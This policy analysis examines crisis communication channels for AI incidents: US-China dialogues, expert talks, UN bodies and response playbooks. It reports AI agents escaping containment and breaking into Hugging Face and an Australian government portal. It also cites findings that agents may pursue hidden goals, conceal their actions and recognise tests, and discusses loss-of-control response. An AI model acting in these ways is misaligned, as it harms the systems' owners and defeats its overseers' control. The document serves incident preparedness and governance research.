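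Some channels between governments survive bad relations. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open centres, staffed day and night, to exchange routine technical notices, including warnings of missile launches. When Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in February 2023, with relations at their worst in decades, it said it would keep sending the launch notices, which protect the sender as much as the receiver.

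It also helps when officials know each other personally. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists the autumn of 2020 among past crises, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming and, according to published accounts, reminded him that they had known each other for five years. When the call became public, Donald Trump accused Milley of treason.

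### Two years of American and Chinese talks about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint text and held no second round. But that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in writing.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI between their governments. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who argued that the talks would give Washington some insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Congress, but it would also give Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less in the talks.

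The US and China held the first meeting of their new AI dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. During Xi's state visit a few days later, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their two statements, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use "SI".

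The two governments have put nothing in writing about the channel beyond these parallel announcements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the announcements do not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In a New York speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He mentioned the channel again without describing it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

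Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. In the account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed only that the two countries prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report.

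The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons was narrower but is better supported than the Shenzhen understanding, for which there is so far only one side's word. Trump's claim that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" is vaguer still. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, asked the White House for details but had received none by publication.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. By early December neither government seems to have published an account of it, and neither has said that the incident channel is working or that anyone has used it. The presidents were due to meet days later, for the fourth time this year. Officers from the two armed forces met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety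 at sea. The two sides have not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often, can reach their presidents and have other things to bargain with. But a tariff dispute could end the AI talks as well. Bessent also told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models, although the best-documented break-ins of 2026 came from American ones. An official who starts from that assumption will find it hard to believe a Chinese colleague who calls to report an accident.

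### What experts can carry

Experts can sometimes talk when their governments will not. People call these talks Track 2 when only people outside government take part, and Track 1.5 when officials join them.

The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs starting in 1957, show what channels between experts can achieve. At the London meeting of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. The offer did not produce a full test ban, but the idea had reached a head of government about three months after a private meeting. In 1986, when the two governments were not negotiating a test ban, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet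 test site by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

For AI, the best-known equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which senior scientists from China and the West, including Turing Award winners, have met since 2023. In their Beijing statement of March 2024, they warned that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" (quoted in Lawfare, a website on national security law). They also proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, the group asked governments for emergency preparedness agreements covering incident reporting and contingency plans. In Shanghai in July 2025, it focused on keeping advanced systems under human control.

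These texts show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on wording for much of what a notification module would need, but not that either government accepts that wording. Most of the signatories already worried about extreme risk, so they agreed more easily than officials would.

Other dialogues are harder to assess. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2020 its leaders, a retired American general and a former Chinese vice-minister, jointly published an essay on limits for AI in war. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese academics in Geneva in 2023. The Geneva meetings produced no public text, and outsiders can only guess whether they changed anything.

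Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that Track 2 talks between experts are valuable but cannot replace direct talks between governments. That is right for an emergency, because an academic cannot assure another government that an attack was an accident. Before an emergency, experts have more freedom than officials to try out wording and disagree with their own governments.

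Contact between national AI institutes is both governmental and technical, because their staff are technical people who work for governments. Ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had already done, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By July 2025 it had run three joint exercises in which several institutes tested the same models and compared results, the last of them on AI agents. Investigators from several countries would have to do similar work after an incident.

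China is not a member of the network. It set up its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025, and at its Shanghai conference in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). If an American model caused harm in China, the institutes could quickly settle what had happened among America's allies, but those allies would not be the ones in doubt. One joint test with the Chinese association, on a harmless open model, would probably do more to prepare for a crisis than another test among the existing members.

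### Choices for the people who build one

Secret talks let officials make concessions they might not make in public. In 1962 Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the deal might have failed if he had said it publicly. But officials can be attacked when secret contacts are exposed, as General Mark Milley was over his calls to his Chinese counterpart. Experts run the same risk with less protection, especially now that the Nvidia scandal has made contact with Chinese officials look suspicious in Washington. A reasonable compromise is to publish that the channel exists, who runs it and what it is for, while keeping the messages confidential.

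Leaders can commit their governments but lack the expertise to interpret technical logs, so an AI channel probably needs engineers as well. Technical staff would exchange small notices every week, and a fixed rule would determine when a matter goes to ministers. The United States and Russia tried something similar in 2013, when they agreed to also use their nuclear notification centres to warn each other of cyber incidents. According to press reports, the United States first used the channel for a serious cyber matter in late October 2016, when it warned Russia against interfering in the presidential election, and Russia gave a noncommittal reply. With no such use in the previous three years, the channel had earned little trust.

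Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose modeling the AI talks on the military maritime consultations that the two countries have held since 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. But the maritime consultations had existed for three years when the calls went unanswered in 2001, and China suspended the talks for more than a year after Pelosi's visit. They have since resumed, and the two navies had agreed on topics for 2027 by the end of the Shanghai meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

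Two governments can set up a direct line faster than twenty can. But a line between Washington and Beijing would leave out other countries affected by AI incidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into an Australian government data portal. Starting with two governments and passing serious notices on to affected countries would add little delay.

### Whether it would work tonight

Channels weaken unnoticed as officials change. The White House official who led the American side in Geneva left government when Biden did. In 2023 China replaced its defence minister after seven months in the post, having refused to let him meet his American counterpart while the United States had sanctions on him. With each change the two sides lose a personal contact, and sometimes they forget what they had agreed to call an incident.

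Anyone deciding whether a channel is ready can ask for evidence of the following. The tests in the second column are suggestions, and the third column gives what is publicly known about the US-China AI channel.

| Sign | How to test it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A named office answers at any hour | Call at night without notice, and expect a reply within an hour | Neither government has named an office |
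| Both sides mean the same by "incident" | Give each ten invented cases and compare which ones it would report | No published definition |
| Messages prove genuine when normal networks fail | Switch to the back-up during a test | Unknown |
| Companies tell the office in time | Measure the hours from discovery to report | No federal duty in the United States; California law allows 15 days for most reports |
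| The channel survives a quarrel | Look for messages sent in a bad month | No known use |
| New staff can run it | Repeat a drill after people change | No announced drill |

The IAEA tests its channels for nuclear accidents by sending messages to its members' contact points and, every few years, running a full exercise in which dozens of countries respond to an invented disaster. International Crisis Group has suggested joint simulations for American and Chinese defence officials. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete accounts of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Experts from both countries could write a dozen such scenarios without anybody's permission, and the first drill could use one about the power grid.

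## Using the United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue in a crisis

A hotline between Washington and Beijing would carry those two governments' versions of an incident, with no neutral party to judge between them. Other countries would hear only what the two chose to share. Two United Nations bodies could help with both problems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. Neither was designed for emergencies, but most agreements that followed past crises came from existing bodies, which is a reason to examine what these two could do at short notice.

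### What governments created

*Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a four-page UN General Assembly resolution, sets the rules for both bodies. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/325, without a vote, on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

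The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year for governments, and it may write thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and campaigners take part alongside governments. Each session's two co-chairs write a summary, but the resolution does not provide for the Dialogue to make decisions. The co-chairs of the second session must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital policy that led to the creation of both the Panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September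 2027, when governments may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has its own budget. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invites donations, which the UN must disclose. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, have funded the Panel so far. The Panel's first report lists 21 secretariat staff, but nine of them are rapporteurs from other UN bodies and only three help with editing and drafting.

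The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue must stay out of military matters. A June 2025 draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (United Nations, 2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. By the United Nations draft of 17 July, negotiators had applied the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The Panel interprets this as excluding autonomous weapons and the military aspects of malicious use of chemical and biological technology.

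The exclusion of military matters could do the most damage where a neutral account would be most valuable. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power grid, either government could declare the matter military and tell the Panel not to examine it. The break-in at Hugging Face did not raise this problem, because one company's systems had attacked another's.

### A warning ten days before the break-in

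The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The members describe it as a broad consensus that nobody has to endorse in full. Its main warning is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which they can either make consequential decisions about AI now, without enough scientific evidence, or wait for the evidence and risk acting too late.

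The Panel also explained why the evidence is slow to arrive. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. Models can memorise published tests and may recognise when they are being tested. The members added that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that cases of agents violating their instructions were accumulating. Ten days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning was too general for any government to have used it to prevent the attack. But because the Panel had described this kind of failure beforehand, it would be hard to accuse its members of inventing the danger in response.

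The evidence dilemma is a reason to prepare, because a government that waits for clear evidence may get it from a disaster. The Panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, so it can't tell governments what to prepare. It went no further than calling a UN platform for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

The UN had scheduled the first Global Dialogue for 6 and 7 July in Geneva, beside a UN summit on AI, so that governments could start from the Panel's findings. The resolution asks only for a co-chairs' summary, so nobody could expect commitments from the Dialogue. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If governments keep to that timetable, the Dialogue will not take up the incidents of summer 2026 until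 ten months after they happened.

### How fast the Panel can speak

The Panel can move faster than the Dialogue. The resolution provides for an annual report "including thematic briefs", which a strict reader might take to mean chapters of that report, but the members read it as permission to publish briefs separately whenever an issue arises. They first did so on 21 September, with an assessment of the Hugging Face breach. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The Panel can therefore issue a brief at short notice, and no government can delay it.

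The Panel published its brief ten weeks after the attack ended on 13 July. For most of that time it had little to analyse. OpenAI published its technical report in late August, together with one by METR and Redwood Research, two outside firms it had enlisted to assess one part of the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The brief followed less than four weeks later. The members may also have timed it for the Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, and they released it unedited, so the Panel could probably work faster. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, was online by 25 July, but it is an AI-generated summary of what was already public, and no scientist had signed it.

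The brief was useful because it drew lessons from the incident and gave some support both to those who blamed OpenAI and to those who blamed the technology. The Panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages listing failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Making such a system more competent only makes it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The members separated these findings from speculation about more capable agents, and declined to predict a severe loss of control.

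The Panel's brief is roughly what an agreed account of an incident should look like, but the Panel depended on others for its facts. Its figures for the agents and their messages, as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, are the ones METR had published in August. Two days after the brief came out, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed in New York that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a portal for the country's health insurance statistics, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. The resolution does not entitle the Panel to ask companies or governments about other incidents.

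### Five needs, and what the IAEA had

In the days after a crisis begins, governments would want an agreed account of what happened, a convener that rivals accept, staff who can draft agreements, access to the evidence, and the power to act. The IAEA at the time of Chernobyl is the obvious benchmark.

| Need | IAEA in 1986 | Panel and Dialogue in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed account | Its own experts, and a meeting that August at which Soviet scientists explained the accident | One brief, ten weeks after the event | They have it, but slowly |
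| Convener acceptable to rivals | A board on which both superpowers sat | A two-day meeting once a year; the United States opposes a UN role | A small change could allow special sessions, but not win over Washington |
| Drafting secretariat | Lawyers, engineers and two sets of guidelines | Three people who help edit reports | A small change could supply it |
| Access to evidence | What the Soviet government chose to give | What companies and governments publish | A small change could bring voluntary submissions; they lack any power to compel |
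| Power to act | It could open negotiations and arrange help on request | None | They lack it |

The IAEA was not much stronger than the Panel in the last two rows. It could not enter a Soviet reactor hall without Soviet consent, and its experts relied so heavily on Soviet scientists for their first account of the accident that they had to revise it in 1992, putting less blame on the operators and more on the reactor's design. Governments still reached agreement, which suggests that the convener and the drafting staff matter more for agreeing on a notification duty than powers of investigation do. The UN bodies also compare worst with the IAEA on convener and drafting staff, since by 1986 the IAEA had existed for almost thirty years and had a regular budget.

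The drafting gap would be fairly easy to close. Three editors cannot write a treaty, but governments could lend lawyers for a few weeks, and outside experts could supply a text. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that the UN's technology office, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat, write procedures for cross-border incidents in advance. Some governments may resist giving that office more work. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that member states did not want the secretariat there, partly because UN entities compete for mandates and money.

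### Scientists under pressure

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argue from the experience of climate change that a shared, science-based picture of reality is an important first step towards collective action. The Panel has some advantages in providing one, since its members come from every region, including two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, and it serves countries that could not assess an incident themselves. The preliminary report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. It adds that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

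Oweke compares the Panel with the bodies that assess climate change and biodiversity. The climate body takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports and the biodiversity body takes three, because governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. The AI Panel skips these steps, so it can work quickly enough to be of some use in a crisis, but governments can more easily disown findings they haven't approved. Its thematic briefs, which matter most in an emergency, also receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

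Developing countries had wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance, while rich countries firmly opposed any channel for it. Both groups worried about the technology companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and notes that the resolution does not specify how the Panel should decide its rules of procedure. If another incident involved OpenAI, a member employed by one of its competitors could help judge it. Members must keep disclosing such interests, but the resolution does not specify when a member should step aside.

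The co-chairs also have to decide how strongly to word their warnings. When reporters asked about recent predictions of human extinction, Joëlle Barral, a panel member from Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio said at the same event that people should distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Two days later he told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", as Reuters reported in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Bengio's two statements are compatible, but an official who wanted to dismiss the Panel would quote the second.

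### Washington's refusal, and the Security Council

The American position is the greatest obstacle to using either body. The United States let the resolution pass in 2025, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the Panel's members, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. On 22 September Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The preliminary report estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Universal membership gives an agreement legitimacy, but the other 191 UN members could not make one work without those two countries.

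The Security Council is the only UN body that could act immediately in a crisis, as it did after September 11, because its decisions bind every member and it is not limited to non-military matters. Governments first discussed AI there in 2023. On 23 September 2026 the Council heard Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face but reached no agreement. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body, while the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The United States and China can each veto any decision, so if one of them caused a crisis, the Council could probably meet within hours but would probably not agree on a response.

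There may still be room for limited cooperation. Kratsios wanted international cooperation to concentrate on sharing best practices, which is one of the tasks the resolution gives the Dialogue. An American delegation could therefore discuss how countries report AI incidents without going back on its position. Proposals from company chiefs made this easier to defend. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed "narrow" agreements that every government could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Clément Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

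Other governments want more than the Dialogue provides. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed to a call for member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Dialogue has no automatic trigger for a meeting, and neither the declaration nor Guterres's statement creates one.

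### The older scientific report

The Panel followed an earlier attempt at a shared account, a series of reports that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Bengio leads this report as well, and the Panel cites it as a source for the evidence dilemma.

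The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has its secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff test advanced models. In an emergency, its writers could probably understand technical logs sooner than the Panel's small secretariat could, but a government that distrusted Britain or its allies would find their conclusions easier to reject than the Panel's. It would be sensible for both groups to work from the same evidence, with the British institute's technical staff helping to establish what happened and the Panel publishing an account for all UN members. Guterres has already encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the Panel. A weakness of this plan is that Bengio heads both efforts, so an attack on his impartiality would damage both.

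### What to change before the 2027 review

The resolution allows the Panel to set up working groups as needed, so it could create a permanent group on AI capabilities and risks without further approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested such a group during the negotiations, with a remit that included possible thresholds. The group could agree on a standard two-page format for incident reports, covering what its members consider established, what they dispute and which evidence they have requested. A first report within a week of an incident would inevitably contain errors, so it should include a revision date. The group could also publish in advance a list of warning events that can be judged yes or no. This should fit the Panel's mandate, since saying whether an event has happened is not prescribing policy.

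The second Dialogue offers the best opening for anyone who has already drafted a notification module. Its co-chairs, whom the President of the General Assembly appoints, must consult governments on priority areas, and someone could propose incident notification as one of them without presenting the draft text. If the "common understandings" in 2027 said that governments should warn one another of serious AI incidents, negotiators drafting an agreement after a crisis would have something to build on, as the Chernobyl negotiators did.

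Larger changes would need a new decision by the Assembly. Governments could let the Secretary-General call a special session of the Dialogue within days of a serious incident, give the secretariat regular funding, and state that the Panel may examine an incident whose military character is in dispute. The review is the natural time to ask for all three. But according to Oweke, governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on a fuller one, and a government that dislikes the Panel could use the review to narrow its mandate or let it lapse.

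## Acting in the first days and months after a shock

The UN's Global Dialogue meets once a year, and its Scientific Panel took ten weeks to assess the Hugging Face break-in. So national governments and the company involved will do most of the early work after a shock. Some AI safety advocates want a playbook for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. It would settle who drafts the public explanation, who briefs officials, which policy to ask for, which bad ideas to rebut in advance and which foreign counterparts to call. The advocates have not said who would fill each role. The table assigns roles for a government and extends the timeline to a binding text, but its assignments and later dates are only suggestions.

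| When | Step | Who | What they should have at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Start establishing the facts | Developer, national cyber agency, AI institute | Preserved logs; a call to affected governments |
| Day 1 | Contain the harm | Developer, cloud companies, operators of affected systems | The AI system cut off, or a list of where it may still be running |
| Days 2–3 | Explain the event | Head of government's office and an independent scientist | A dated statement of what is known, disputed and unknown |
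| Week 1 | Choose the module that fits | Foreign ministry lawyers, AI institute | One or two pages that match the event |
| Weeks 2–4 | Table it | Foreign minister and a co-sponsor the rival accepts | A place and date for talks |
| Weeks 2–4 | Secure interim commitments | Heads of government | Parallel public pledges |
| Months 2–6 | Agree a binding text | Negotiators, then legislators | A signed agreement that applies provisionally |

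### Finding the cause

Leaders will be under pressure to respond before they know who or what is responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the American president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide.

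The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed Beijing's help at once to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China on the first day would find it very hard to ask for that help a week later.

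The players also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A crisis plan should put these steps first and delay accusations until investigators have evidence. The exercise is better evidence of what people would argue about than of what a cabinet would do, because only 17 of the 50 places went to current or former officials, and the rest went to analysts.

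Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that allies investigate together and announce their findings jointly, as Britain and the EU did in 2024 when they blamed Russia for cyberattacks. A joint announcement shows unity but is unlikely to convince the accused government. So after an incident between the United States and China, engineers from both countries would need to examine the same logs.

### Containing the harm

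In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) says that researchers have written far more about preventing a loss of control than about what to do afterwards. He proposes automatic circuit breakers to stop a system that has escaped control by accident, and measures that escalate in stages for a system that actively resists. He also sorts incidents into three classes of severity to keep the response proportionate.

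The developer can usually act fastest, by withdrawing access to the model. Cloud companies can look for copies of it on their machines and cut off its access to the hardware it needs. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) provides protocols for such responses. These measures do little about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

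*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced that problem. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials could pressure its developer, but that meant admitting a failure and harming a company they had promoted. Then a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and pressuring FlowGPT's developer became useless.

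Switching everything off also does harm. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but doubted that the United States knew which those were or could coordinate with the companies running them. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their own computers because central advice had not reached them in time. Governments therefore need to decide beforehand what to disconnect and who may order it.

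### Explaining the event

Advocates of the 72-hour playbook claim that communication research by Shanto Iyengar and Robert Entman supports their emphasis on speed. They say leading news media largely settle within 48 to 72 hours whether people see one bad model or a general danger in AI development. The research supports the idea that framing matters, but these studies did not test a deadline of two or three days.

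In *Is Anyone Responsible?*, Iyengar studied how television news affects whom people blame. He compared episodic reports, which tell the story of a particular case, with thematic reports, which describe a general condition. According to Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary of his experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment, people who saw thematic reports blamed causes such as economic conditions and failed government programmes, while people who saw reports about particular poor individuals were more likely to blame the poor. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concludes that television's preference for episodic reports leads viewers to hold private actors responsible instead of governments. Stories about one company's careless test would probably also direct anger at the company and away from AI policy.

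Framing does not always have a clear effect. Simmons (2019) gave people accounts of a police shooting that stressed either the officer's good record or the racial differences between the police and the community. The effects of framing were inconclusive, but blame varied significantly with people's race and ideology. This suggests that people's existing beliefs about AI may matter more than who speaks first.

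Bell and Entman (2011) examined television coverage of President Bush's 2001 and 2003 tax cuts, which Congress debated for months. An older study by Entman, which is closer to a crisis, compared American coverage of a Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983 with coverage of an Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. Journalists mostly presented the first as a moral outrage and the second as a technical mistake. An AI incident could divide the publics of two countries in the same way, but the comparison does not show how soon an interpretation becomes fixed.

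In July 2026 the public did not learn that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack until five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Speaking early is still worthwhile because journalists need someone to quote, but a confident explanation that turns out to be false could discredit the people who gave it. The first statement should include the time of the next one and practical instructions for those most at risk. The European officials found such instructions more useful than broad warnings or silence.

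### From a module to a binding text

By the end of the first week, officials should know which gap the event exposed. If a government learned too late that a foreign AI system had entered its networks, the notification module fits. If a company could not stop its own system, governments could promise to acquire shutdown powers and help one another use them. A reckless training run would be a reason to temporarily freeze the largest runs. If a chatbot helped someone start an epidemic, proposing such a freeze would look opportunistic, and ministers would need a module on misuse instead.

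The choice of sponsor also matters. Wilkinson and colleagues think countries such as Singapore, Switzerland and the Netherlands could offer a neutral venue, cast deciding votes or use their control of a chokepoint in the supply chain. Washington and Beijing might each find it easier to accept a text from Singapore than one from the other.

Leaders can make interim commitments before a treaty exists. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and negotiators initialled the test ban about six weeks later. After an AI incident, two governments could promise to pause the kind of test that went wrong and to preserve the evidence. Such promises are fragile. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September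 1961.

No one seems to have measured well how long policy windows stay open. Wilkinson and colleagues say they close as attention shifts, interests harden or another crisis begins, but give no duration. Congress passed a bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The American law on reporting cyber incidents came 15 months after the SolarWinds hack became public. The treaties most people count as successes came between five months (Chernobyl) and 28 months (the ozone hole) after the shock.

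These figures show when governments finished, not when the opportunity would have ended, and they leave out failed attempts. Four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012, a bill to extend background checks for gun buyers failed in the US Senate, although polls showed that most Americans supported it. Organised opposition can end the opportunity while the public still cares. A month for interim pledges and six months for a signed text are reasonable planning deadlines, but the evidence for them is thin.

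### The national plans underneath

A government that promises to warn others within 24 hours can keep that promise only if its own emergency system works. China's plans for AI emergencies build on its general emergency system, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, early detection, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and define four levels of severity.

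In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data, and regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. The episode shows that Chinese regulators can act quickly against a product, though the harm was far from catastrophic.

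Zhang and colleagues want to strengthen the first two phases by requiring frontier safety policies. In these policies, a company names dangerous capabilities, commits to testing for them and states in advance what it will do if a model reaches each threshold. Regulators would require the policy and the tests before registering a model. California, New York and the EU already have similar requirements or codes, so officials in rival countries would at least have comparable documents to discuss. Zhang and colleagues admit that these policies mainly address dangers that companies can foresee and measure, and do little for response and recovery. Companies can also weaken voluntary policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

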